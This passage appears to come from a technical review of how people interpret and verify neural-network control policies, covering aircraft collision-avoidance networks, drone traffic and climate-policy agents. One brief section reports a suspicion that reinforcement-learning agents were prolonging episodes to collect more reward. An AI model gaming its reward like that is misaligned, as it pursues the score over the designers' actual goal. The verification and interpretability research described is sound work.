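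Agreement with the network matters more than the score for reading a plot, but a single percentage doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a tree with 100 boxes to a network that switches connections in a power grid. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, and its top-three agreement was 99.9%. Most of the mismatches would be harmless if the network's leading choices usually had nearly equal values, but if the mismatches were concentrated in the states just before a failure, the tree would be wrong where an engineer most needs it. Colouring each box by how often the tree and the network disagree would show which is true.

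## Aircraft collision avoidance: slices compared with proofs

Engineers who build collision avoidance systems draw their policies much as the Racetrack tool draws a track, with position on the axes and colour showing the chosen turn. But some versions of these systems have more than a hundred million states, too many to draw. Researchers also have tools that can prove what a network does throughout a region of states, so they can check for behaviour that the plots don't show.

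### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and advise a manoeuvre when a collision threatens. ACAS Xa, for airliners, advises the pilot to climb or descend. Van Beek (2021) describes it in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* as a more flexible successor to TCAS II, which uses fixed rules. ACAS Xu is for large drones and can also advise turns, and ACAS sXu is for small drones.

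The designers model how encounters develop, with penalties for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. From this model, a program computes in advance a table that gives a score for every possible advisory in every state. The aircraft looks up its current state in the table and follows the advisory with the best score.

The full table for ACAS Xu's turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) started from a thinned version with 120 million states and five scores for each, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. They trained a network with 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. The network takes up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the thinned table's size.

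In many states the two best scores are almost equal, so a small error in a score can change the advisory. When Julian and colleagues trained the network to minimise the ordinary squared error, it kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. It kept 90–94% when they gave a heavier penalty to errors that could change which advisory was best.

### Reading a policy plot

The table stores a score for each of five advisories. One of them, "clear of conflict", means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

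Seven variables describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder). The standard plot shows two of them. The middle column gives the number of values each variable takes in an early ACAS sXu table, as reported in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020).

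| Variable | Values | In the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder, $\rho$ | 20 | Position on the page |
| Direction of the intruder, $\theta$ | 41 | Position on the page |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, $\psi$ | 41 | Fixed |
| Ownship's speed, $v_{own}$ | 6 | Fixed |
| Intruder's speed, $v_{int}$ | 12 | Fixed |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, $\tau$ | 10 | Fixed |
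| Previous advisory, $a_{prev}$ | 5 | Fixed |

The plot is a view from above, with the ownship at the origin. The colour at each point shows the advisory the ownship would receive if the intruder were there. The plot is a slice because the intruder's heading, shown by a small aircraft in the corner, is the same at every point.

Julian and colleagues drew these slices for the original table, the network and four versions of origami, another compression method, which merges similar parts of the table. In a head-on encounter with $\tau = 0$, the table's regions have jagged borders because the system uses the nearest stored state. The network's regions have similar shapes but smooth borders.

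The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of the stored states. Those differences weren't necessarily faults. In one simulated encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the ownship passed safely in front of the intruder. The ownship following the table turned too late, changed direction and had a near mid-air collision, which for these systems means coming within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation. Across 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table.

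The slices exposed a fault in the most heavily compressed origami table. At $\tau = 0$, with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, its plot was almost identical to the original table's, so that slice alone would not have revealed the fault. At $\tau = 60$, the intruder is a minute away from losing vertical separation, so the policy should be very different. The compressed table gave the same advice as at $\tau = 0$ and therefore issued unnecessary alerts.

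### One plot out of 147,600

In the ACAS sXu table, 20 distances and 41 directions fill one plot with 820 states. The number of different plots is

$$41 \times 6 \times 12 \times 10 \times 5 = 147{,}600,$$

and together they show about 121 million states. At one plot per second, a person would need 41 hours to look at them all.

Even that would cover only the values stored in the table, while a network also computes an advisory for every distance, heading and speed in between. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Reluplex* about their own policy plot. They drew it from a finite set of samples, so the network could give a wrong advisory somewhere between them.

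An encounter also moves from one plot to another. The stored headings are 9 degrees apart, so an ownship in a strong turn reaches the plot for the next heading every three seconds, even if the intruder flies straight. $\tau$ may also be decreasing, and each new advisory becomes the previous advisory one second later. A single plot therefore shows the policy's first response to a situation but not what happens next.

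### Checking a whole region

Formal verification tools can cover the states between the samples. The user specifies a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have there. The tool then proves that the property holds for every input in the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

A small invented network shows how this is possible. Let $x$ be a scaled distance between 0 and 1, and let the network compute the margin by which a turn beats "clear of conflict":

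$$m(x) = 0.5 - 100\,\big[\max(0, x-0.50) - 2\max(0, x-0.51) + \max(0, x-0.52)\big].$$

The ownship should turn at every distance, so the margin $m$ should always be positive. Sampling $x$ at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1 gives a margin of 0.5 at all 51 points, so their plot is a flat line. But at $x = 0.51$ the margin is $-0.5$, and the network gives the wrong advisory everywhere between 0.505 and 0.515.

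A verifier finds this by considering cases. Each of the three $\max$ terms is either zero or a straight line, which gives eight combinations, but only four are possible because any $x$ above 0.52 is also above 0.51 and 0.50. In each case $m$ is a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end. Checking the ends at 0, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 1 therefore finds the fault. If all five values had been positive, the check would have proved that $m$ is positive for every $x$ from 0 to 1.

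Each of the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 such neurons, so trying all $2^{300}$ combinations is impossible. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing neurons to break the $\max$ rule and then repairing them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only if the same neuron keeps needing repair. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

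Other tools are faster because they compute upper and lower bounds on the outputs instead of exact values. If the bounds are too wide, the tool divides the region into smaller pieces and computes bounds for each piece.

### Ten properties of 45 networks

The ACAS Xu designers had by then replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

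| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
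| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left, the network advises a weak left or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other checks of consistent behaviour in a particular region | Each proved for the 1 network tested |

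The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table. It confirmed a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 were less serious. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. The usefulness of a proof or counterexample depends on the property being checked, and someone has to decide whether a violation matters.

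A single counterexample also doesn't show how common violations are. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that an input from the region violates a property. It tests a version of property 2 that forbids "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, whereas the original forbids it from being the worst.

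In 2017, proving property 1 for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing. The same properties are now a standard test for new tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of property and network. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network to which they apply, including the four for which property 1 had remained unproved.

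### Small pockets of wrong advice

Irfan and colleagues took the properties from the table instead of writing them by hand. They trained 50 small networks for an ACAS sXu prototype and grouped neighbouring table states with the same advisory into blocks. A verifier then checked whether the network gave that advisory throughout each block. Where it didn't, they split the block to find which parts were wrong.

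They excluded five networks whose training data always gave the same advisory and tested about 1% of the blocks for the other 45. Every tested network gave some wrong advice. The median network had no wrong advice in 99.66% of the tested volume, but the worst had none in just 67.03%. In one of the largest blocks, the advisory should have been "clear of conflict", but the network advised something else in a few small pockets.

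Pockets like these are easy to miss in a slice. The researchers stopped splitting a block when it spanned 5% of the range of each input. A plot of one network fixes the heading and the two speeds, which are three of its five inputs. If a pocket spans 5% of the range of each, a plot with randomly chosen fixed values has a $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000, chance of passing through it. Once the verifier had found the pockets, Irfan and colleagues could choose the right slice and draw them.

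### Following the encounter

None of the properties so far guarantees that the aircraft will avoid each other. Property 3 guarantees that the ownship won't be told "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming straight at it, but not that the advised turn will come soon enough or that the next advisory won't undo it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks.

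They therefore combined verification with the physics of flight. The method, called reachability analysis, divides the state space into small cells and keeps a list of the cells that an encounter could be in. At the start, the list contains every cell in which an intruder could first appear. Each second, the method does three things for every cell $c$ on the list:

1. It uses a verifier to find $A_c$, the set of all advisories that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
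2. For each advisory $a$ in $A_c$, it calculates a region $F(c,a)$ that contains every state the aircraft could reach one second later.
3. It adds every cell that overlaps this region to the next list.

In symbols, if $R_t$ is the list at second $t$, then

$$R_{t+1} = \bigcup_{c \in R_t}\ \bigcup_{a \in A_c} \{c' : c' \cap F(c,a) \neq \emptyset\}.$$

Cells at the edge of the sensor's range also go on every list, because a new intruder could appear there. If the lists stop changing and never contain a near mid-air collision, the system is safe under the assumptions about how the aircraft fly. If a collision cell appears, the result is inconclusive, because the method treats every advisory in $A_c$ as possible from anywhere in the cell and so may have followed a path that no real encounter could take.

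ACAS Xa and Xu weren't fully public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built simplified versions, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Irfan and colleagues later applied the method to their ACAS sXu prototype.

| System | Main assumptions | Proved separation when it is needed | When the proof failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Intruder flies level; pilot responds at once | 390 ft vertically (100 needed) | Accelerations up to 6 ft/s² from those assumed |
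| HorizontalCAS | Speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s; exact turns; intruder flies straight | 1,046 ft (500 needed) | Slight variation in turn rates |
| ACAS sXu prototype | Speeds of 186 and 142 ft/s; exact turns; intruder flies straight | 1,000 ft (500 needed) | Turn rates up to 0.2°/s from those assumed |

The HorizontalCAS proof used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks to give alerts more readily, which let them prove safety even with turn rates off by 0.2 degrees per second. They couldn't prove it when both aircraft flew at the same speed or when position measurements could be off by 5%.

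These proofs cover much more than a slice. For ACAS sXu, fixing the two speeds leaves $41 \times 10 \times 5 = 2{,}050$ slices to plot. The proof covers all of them, as well as the positions and headings between the stored values and the whole sequence of advisories. However, it applies to only one of the table's 72 speed combinations.

Under the proof's assumptions, no small pocket of wrong advice in the ACAS sXu networks can lead to a collision at those speeds, because later advisories correct it in time. The same analysis guaranteed only 781 feet of separation for the original table, so the networks' disagreements with the table didn't reduce the guaranteed margin in this case.

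Reachability analysis also produces plots. Julian and Kochenderfer plot the intruder's possible positions at several values of $\tau$, colouring each position by how many of 360 headings are possible there. These plots are projections, but they avoid the usual problem of hidden overlaps. A white point means that no heading is possible there, so a white area around the ownship shows that the aircraft are separated whatever the heading.

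### A fault that appears only over time

Julian and Kochenderfer also found a problem in VerticalCAS that doesn't show up in any policy plot. When they allowed the pilot up to three seconds to respond, the ownship could follow any of the last three advisories, and near mid-air collisions became reachable.

Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an earlier advisory, climbs past the intruder. The intruder is now below, so the network advises a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. This can repeat until the two aircraft meet. Each advisory is sensible for the state in which the network gives it, and a policy plot would correctly show "descend" for an intruder above and "climb" for one below. The fault comes from repeatedly reversing the advice when the pilot responds late. When the researchers added a rule that prevents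 a second reversal, they could prove the system safe despite the delay.

### Collisions with the original networks

The reachability proofs apply to new, smaller networks at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran (2022) showed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the 45 original ACAS Xu networks are not safe across their full range of speeds.

They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which made the analysis easier because a program could run the network on each rounded state instead of analysing its neurons. They started from every possible near mid-air collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the collision could follow from a state in which the intruder was still out of range. When they found such a path, they tested it on the original networks without rounding.

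They usually found a real collision in less than a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. In one case, a fast intruder approached from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its way, but the system turned the ownship back into the intruder's path.

In another case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The switch happened as the intruder crossed directly behind the ownship, where the angle $\theta$ jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A policy plot could show the switch as a boundary between advisories behind the ownship, but only if the axes extended far enough back and someone chose the right speeds, heading and previous advisory.

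Random simulations would rarely have found these cases. When Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found about 7 collisions in 150 million simulations. The ownship's speed in those collisions never exceeded 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964. A low collision rate in simulation can be accurate even if the system itself causes some collisions.

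They did prove safety when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. They also proved that version safe at the HorizontalCAS speeds, and the proof took about a minute. The collisions they found occurred at other speeds and so don't contradict the earlier proofs.

### What plots are still good for

Plots can suggest what to prove. Katz and colleagues used a plot of a head-on encounter to illustrate the kind of behaviour they wanted to verify, with no unnecessary turns and no inconsistent patches in the alert regions. An engineer who sees a solid block of "strong right" in a plot can use a verifier to check whether the network gives that advice at every point in the block.

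Plots also help people interpret counterexamples. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier version of VerticalCAS. They called an advisory "safeable" if the ownship could follow it for one second, then switch to the strongest climb or descent and still avoid a collision. They used Reluplex to search for states in which a safeable advisory existed but the network gave one that wasn't. It found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 searches, or 9.4% (the paper misprints this as 9.14%). In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict".

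Plotting the policy around individual counterexamples revealed two different problems. In one plot, the region for "clear of conflict" extended well into states in which a collision was imminent, which is a genuine fault. In another, the regions where climbing and descending were unsafe met at a single point. The property required the border between the two advisories to pass exactly through that point, and the network's border was slightly off. A trained network is unlikely to meet such a strict requirement, so the researchers concluded that they needed to relax the property. The total number of violations includes both cases.

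They also drew a heat map of all the counterexamples that followed a "clear of conflict" advisory. Most were at around $\tau = 7$ seconds, which could help with retraining. The map's vertical stripes are an artifact of Reluplex, which tends to return points on the edge of the region it is searching. The map's density is not a reliable measure of how much of each area is unsafe, because each search returned at most one point, however large the fault was.

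Van Beek used policy plots to interpret ACAS Xa, whose logic is hard to read directly. Each point comes from a simulated encounter and is plotted by time to closest approach and relative altitude. She plotted the older TCAS II in the same way so that its known rules could help explain the newer system. Because each advisory occurs during an encounter, the plots exclude combinations of variables that never arise. However, she couldn't choose exactly when the system would issue an advisory, so the points are unevenly spaced.

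A more recent approach, called a Safety Net, uses proofs to decide where to trust the network. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a verifier compares the network with the original table in each box of the state space, and the system combines the network with a lookup table. This can guarantee that the system gives the same advice as the original table, but it doesn't prove that the advice is safe.

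### A heat map of average actions

Formal proofs need a fairly small network and a precise model of how the aircraft move. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues studied a problem that is harder to analyse, in which drones climb and descend through layers of city traffic. In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (SESAR Innovation Days, 2023), they used a heat map to find out what their networks had learned.

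The drones had to reach a target layer without coming within 50 metres horizontally and 7.62 metres vertically of another aircraft. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come this close if neither changes course. Avoiding one aircraft can create a secondary conflict with another. The researchers trained four networks. One controlled only vertical speed, one controlled horizontal and vertical speed, one controlled horizontal speed and heading, and one controlled all three. The researchers compared each network with MVP, a conventional algorithm that changes course only when there is a conflict.

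The largest network receives 54 numbers, four about the drone and ten about each of five nearby aircraft. The heat maps plot two of these inputs, the time until the first listed aircraft's closest approach and its horizontal distance at that moment. The colour shows the average action the network chose in simulation. Left and right turns would cancel out in an average, so for heading and horizontal speed the researchers averaged the size of the change. The maps therefore show how hard the drone turns but not in which direction.

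The map for the network that controls only vertical speed has a sharp line at 50 metres, where a conflict begins. The other three maps have no such line. Those networks changed course even when the predicted distance was more than 50 metres, although the reward did not directly encourage this. Groot and colleagues interpret this as prevention, in which the drone makes a small change early and leaves itself more room.

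The drone may be reacting to a different aircraft. If the first aircraft on the list will pass at 100 metres while the second is in conflict, the map shows the drone's response to the second at 100 metres. But the same mixing should have blurred the line in the map for vertical speed, and that line is sharp. A map that used only moments with no conflict would show whether other aircraft explain the response.

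Two of the networks that acted early, one controlling horizontal and vertical speed and the other controlling horizontal speed and heading, had fewer secondary conflicts than MVP with the same controls. The network for horizontal speed and heading also had fewer intrusions, where aircraft came too close. It was worse than MVP at resolving conflicts, with 0.33% becoming intrusions compared with 0.15% for MVP, but it had fewer conflicts to resolve. This fits the idea that acting early prevents conflicts.

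The evidence for the link is indirect. The network with all three controls also acted outside conflicts, but it had many more conflicts, probably because it climbed and descended slowly and so spent longer among the other traffic. Early action is therefore not enough by itself. The researchers suggest adding early action to conventional algorithms, which would also be a good test of their explanation. If MVP with early course changes had fewer secondary conflicts than ordinary MVP, the heat map would have revealed a useful rule. Another test would be to block the network's course changes whenever there is no conflict and see whether secondary conflicts increase.

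## Climate policy agents: averages and variables that move together

The drone heat maps showed average actions, and it was hard to tell whether a drone was responding to the variable on the axis or to another that changed with it. The same difficulty occurs in a much smaller problem with only three state variables.

Wolf (2022), in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to choose yearly policies in AYS, a very simplified model of the world's climate and economy. $A$ is the excess carbon in the atmosphere in gigatonnes, $Y$ is yearly economic output in dollars, and $S$ is a stock of knowledge about renewable energy. They change according to

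$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E - \frac{A}{50}, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = (\beta - \theta A)\,Y, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = R - \frac{S}{50}.$$

$E$ is yearly carbon emissions and $R$ is the renewable energy produced. The economy needs energy in proportion to $Y$. Fossil fuels supply a share $1/(1+(S/\sigma)^2)$ of that energy, which falls as knowledge $S$ grows. Carbon slows the economy through $\theta$.

Each year the agent can do nothing, cut the growth parameter $\beta$ from 3% to 1.5%, make renewables cheaper by lowering $\sigma$, or do both. Starting from the model's estimate of today's world, doing nothing adds about 5.2 gigatonnes of carbon in a year, while output grows by 0.9% and renewable knowledge shrinks by 0.5%. With both measures, carbon still rises by 5.0 gigatonnes, but output shrinks by 0.6% and knowledge grows by 0.9%. The agent fails if carbon $A$ passes 345 gigatonnes or output $Y$ drops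 below 40 trillion dollars. It succeeds if it gets close to a state with no excess carbon and unlimited growth.

### What the agents did and what they valued

Wolf used four training algorithms. DQN and DuelDDQN, a more elaborate version of DQN, are forms of deep Q-learning. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward.

With three state variables, a path through a three-dimensional plot, coloured by action, leaves nothing out along that path. Starting from today's values, the agents first took both measures, then dropped the cut in growth when output got close to its floor. Later, with renewable knowledge already high, they cut growth again. Wolf suspected that they were stretching out the episode to collect more reward, since the measures cost nothing. When each measure halved that year's reward, the two Q-learning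 agents used the measures early and then left the economy alone, which supports that reading. (The actor-critic agents never took any measure at all.)

To find out which variables mattered, Wolf used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which divide a network's output at one state into a contribution from each input. Wolf collected 2,000 states that the trained agents visited, picked 500 at random and plotted the contributions to the agents' estimates of future reward:

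| Agent | High carbon $A$ | High output $Y$ | High knowledge $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Raises the estimate | Little effect | Raises it |
| DuelDDQN | Raises it | Raises it | Raises it |
| A2C and PPO | Lowers it | Lowers it | Raises it |

Across the 500 states, the Q-learning agents appear to assign higher values to states with more carbon. But when Wolf mapped the estimates over the possible starting states, all four agents gave the highest values to low carbon and low output. The map holds $S$ at today's value, whereas the 500 states come from whole episodes in which all three variables change together. The thesis doesn't reconcile the two results.

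The agents' interpretations differed far more than their behaviour did. Wolf calls the interpretations "extremely diverse" even though the agents succeeded about equally often. Their success rates did differ during training, when A2C reached the goal in 12% of episodes and the others in 59–65%, but these figures include early failures, and A2C learned slowly. Wolf also tested the best of three training runs for each algorithm from 400 starting states. The two Q-learning agents ended up in exactly the same places, PPO did almost the same, and A2C failed slightly more often. The agents' first actions were also similar. They nearly always took both measures, except that DQN chose only cheaper renewables when carbon and output were both high.

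### Rates of change that add no information

Wolf argued that $A$, $Y$ and $S$ don't fully describe the state because the system also has a velocity, which depends on earlier actions. A second set of agents therefore also received the rates of change of these three variables as inputs. In the SHAP plots, the rates were extremely important, and they mattered much more than $A$, $Y$ and $S$ for the actor-critic agents' choice of action.

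I doubt the plots can support much on this point, because the equations leave no room for a separate velocity. Once you know $A$, $Y$, $S$ and this year's action, you know all three rates, whatever the agent did last year. The formula for the new inputs also has an odd feature. For carbon it is

$$dA_t = E_t - \frac{A_t}{50} + dA_{t-1},$$

which adds each year's rate to the previous total. If carbon rises by 5 gigatonnes a year, this input is 5 in the first year, 10 in the second and 15 in the third. If Wolf's program follows the formula as printed, the "rate of change" is roughly the total change since the start of the episode, so it carries much the same information as $A$.

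The success rates fit this. With the extra inputs, success rose from 59% to 64% for DQN, from 65% to 67% for DuelDDQN and from 12% to 32% for A2C, but fell from 60% to 39% for PPO. Wolf attributes PPO's fall to training settings tuned for the original inputs. A network can rely heavily on an input that adds no new information, and a plot of importance then shows how the network happened to split its reliance between overlapping inputs.

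### Two rules that agree in every visited state

That division can be arbitrary. For example, suppose a system has two state variables, $x$ and $z$, which are equal in every state it visits. One policy sets the action to $a = 1 - x$ and another to $a = 1 - z$. The two policies always act identically, earn the same reward and produce the same plot of visited states. But at $x = 0.9$, $z = 0.1$, a state the system never visits, the first policy gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9.

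There are infinitely many such policies, because

$$a = 1 - x + c\,(x - z)$$

gives the same action for any $c$ as long as $x = z$. Training can't choose between them. Take the simplest possible network, $a = 1 + w_x x + w_z z$, and train it with ordinary gradient descent. Since $x$ and $z$ are always equal, every correction changes both weights by the same amount. Training brings their sum to $-1$, but their difference never moves from its random starting value. If the weights start at 0.3 and $-0.1$, they end at $-0.3$ and $-0.7$, and the network appears to depend mostly on $z$. Swap the starting weights and it appears to depend mostly on $x$.

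Real networks are more complicated than this, and variables are rarely exactly equal. But a similar effect could explain part of the diversity among Wolf's agents, in addition to the differences between the algorithms.

### Averaging over the omitted variables

Suppose someone plots the action against $x$ and has $n$ recorded states $(x_k, z_k)$, where $z_k$ stands for all the omitted variables. In the example, the recorded states are spread evenly along the line $x = z$ from 0 to 1.

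The simplest summary is the average action among recorded states with $x$ close to a given value. The drone heat maps show averages of this kind. For both rules, the average follows the same line, falling from 1 to 0.

Partial dependence instead sets $x$ to a chosen value $v$ in every recorded state and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(v, z_k).$$

The curve falls from 1 to 0 for the rule $1 - x$ and is flat at 0.5 for $1 - z$. The method therefore separates the rules, but only by evaluating the network at states that never occur, such as $(0.9, 0.1)$. It departs from the recorded data slightly less than the fishery's product grid does, because it keeps each recorded combination of omitted variables together and breaks only their link with $x$.

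An average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a policy sets $a = x$ when $z$ is below 0.5 and $a = 1 - x$ otherwise. Half of the terms rise with $v$ and half fall, so the partial dependence is flat at 0.5, although $x$ affects the action in every state. Individual conditional curves avoid this by leaving out the averaging and drawing one curve for each recorded state:

$$\mathrm{ICE}_k(v) = \pi(v, z_k).$$

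Here the curves would form an X, and colouring them by $z$ would explain the shape. Each curve passes through a state the system visits, but its ends can be just as far from any such state.

Accumulated local effects keep closer to the data. The method divides the range of $x$ into intervals with edges $v_0 < v_1 < \dots$ and moves each recorded state only to the two edges of its own interval. It averages the change in the action within each interval and adds up the averages:

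$$\mathrm{ALE}(v_J) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{k:\; v_{j-1} < x_k \le v_j} \big[\pi(v_j, z_k) - \pi(v_{j-1}, z_k)\big],$$

where $n_j$ is the number of recorded states in interval $j$. With intervals of 0.1, the state $(0.55, 0.55)$ leads to tests at $(0.5, 0.55)$ and $(0.6, 0.55)$. The action changes by $-0.1$ under $1 - x$ and not at all under $1 - z$, so this method also separates the rules, without going more than 0.1 from a visited state. Narrower intervals stay closer still, but each then has fewer states to average. And even a tiny step off the line takes the network somewhere it never trained. For the general rule the slope is $-1 + c$, and $c$ is the number that training left to chance.

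### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The methods so far describe how the action changes along an axis. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, start from one state and ask how much each variable contributed to the action there. Let $v(C)$ be the action one would expect knowing only the variables in a set $C$. The Shapley value of variable $i$, out of $n$ variables, is

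$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the variables. This is the average change in the expected action when variable $i$ becomes known, taken over every order in which the variables could become known. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual action and the average action. With two variables, the formula reduces to

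$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(x) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(x,z) - v(z)\big].$$

Everything depends on how one works out the expected action when some variables are unknown. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average over the states that the policy visits and that match the known values:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a).$$

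Here $\pi(s',a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s'$, and $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the policy is in $s'$ when the known variables have the values $s_C$. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, they replace the probability with the expected action. A variable's influence on behaviour is the Shapley value that results. They prove that this average is the best prediction of the policy's output from the known variables, in the sense of least squared error. (The coupled-oscillator case uses the same idea to measure the share of variance explained.)

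At $x = z = 0.9$, both rules give an action of 0.1, and the average action is 0.5. Knowing either variable is enough to predict 0.1, so each variable gets half of the 0.4 drop, an attribution of $-0.2$, under both rules, although each rule uses only one variable.

The alternative, called the marginal version, is to fill in the unknown variables from recorded states without requiring a match. Under the rule $1 - x$, knowing only $z$ then leaves the expected action at 0.5, so $x$ gets the whole $-0.4$ and $z$ gets zero. The version that requires a match is called conditional.

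| Summary of the effect of $x$ | States it evaluates | Rule $1 - x$ | Rule $1 - z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of visited states | Visited states | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| Partial dependence | Each chosen $x$ with every recorded $z$ | Falls from 1 to 0 | Flat at 0.5 |
| Individual conditional curves | Each chosen $x$ with every recorded $z$ | All fall from 1 to 0 | Flat, at different heights |
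| Accumulated local effects | Visited states, with $x$ moved to the edges of its interval | Falls by 1 | Flat |
| Conditional Shapley value at 0.9 | Visited states | $-0.2$ | $-0.2$ |
| Marginal Shapley value at 0.9 | Mixtures of recorded states | $-0.4$ | 0 |

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version. They argue that neural networks usually use all their inputs to some degree, so a value of exactly zero is rarely meaningful, and that a network's output in an impossible state can't be interpreted as behaviour. Other researchers prefer the marginal version because it gives no credit to a variable that the policy doesn't use. I think the right choice depends on the question. $x$ and $z$ are equally informative for predicting what the policy will do in normal operation. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor for $z$ fails needs the marginal version, because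 a failed sensor produces the kind of mixed state that the conditional version leaves out.

The theory also helps clarify what Wolf's plots explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes, such as the reward it later collects, and from predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a car follows a road sign that points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the next junction, the sign points left and gives 2 miles. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the turn, so they share equally the credit for raising the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, at 0.25 each. But both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of the same length, so neither piece of information contributes to the outcome there.

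Wolf's table of contributions explains the networks' predictions of future reward rather than the agents' behaviour. Two further plots explain the largest of the four preferences that the actor networks give to the actions. But agents of this kind usually choose according to the differences between preferences, so adding 5 to all four would raise the largest by 5 without changing what the agent does. To explain behaviour, Wolf could have computed the contributions to each action's probability separately.

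Calculating exact Shapley values requires $v(C)$ for every set of variables. The climate model has 8 such sets, but the drone network, with 54 inputs, has about 18 quadrillion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) describe this amount of computation as an obstacle and offer a faster approximate method.

### SILVER: turning contributions into a readable rule

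Shapley values explain one state at a time, and a thousand such explanations don't add up to a rule that anyone could follow. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, try to build one from them. Their method, SILVER, lists the Shapley values for each state as a vector $\Phi_s = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$ and sorts the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters with centres $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, it looks for a point $X$ about equally far from both, by making

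$$\big|\,\|X - \mu_i\|^2 - \|X - \mu_j\|^2\,\big|$$

as small as possible. It then finds the state that $X$ came from and fits a simple function to these boundary states. The result is a surrogate with an explicit formula. Li and colleagues report that it performed as well as the original networks on two classic control tasks.

The method assumes that states with similar Shapley values lead to the same action. This assumption is reasonable with two actions, but with more than two, a state can lie close to several clusters. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* therefore runs the network at each boundary state, records the action it selects, and fits decision trees and regressions to the results.

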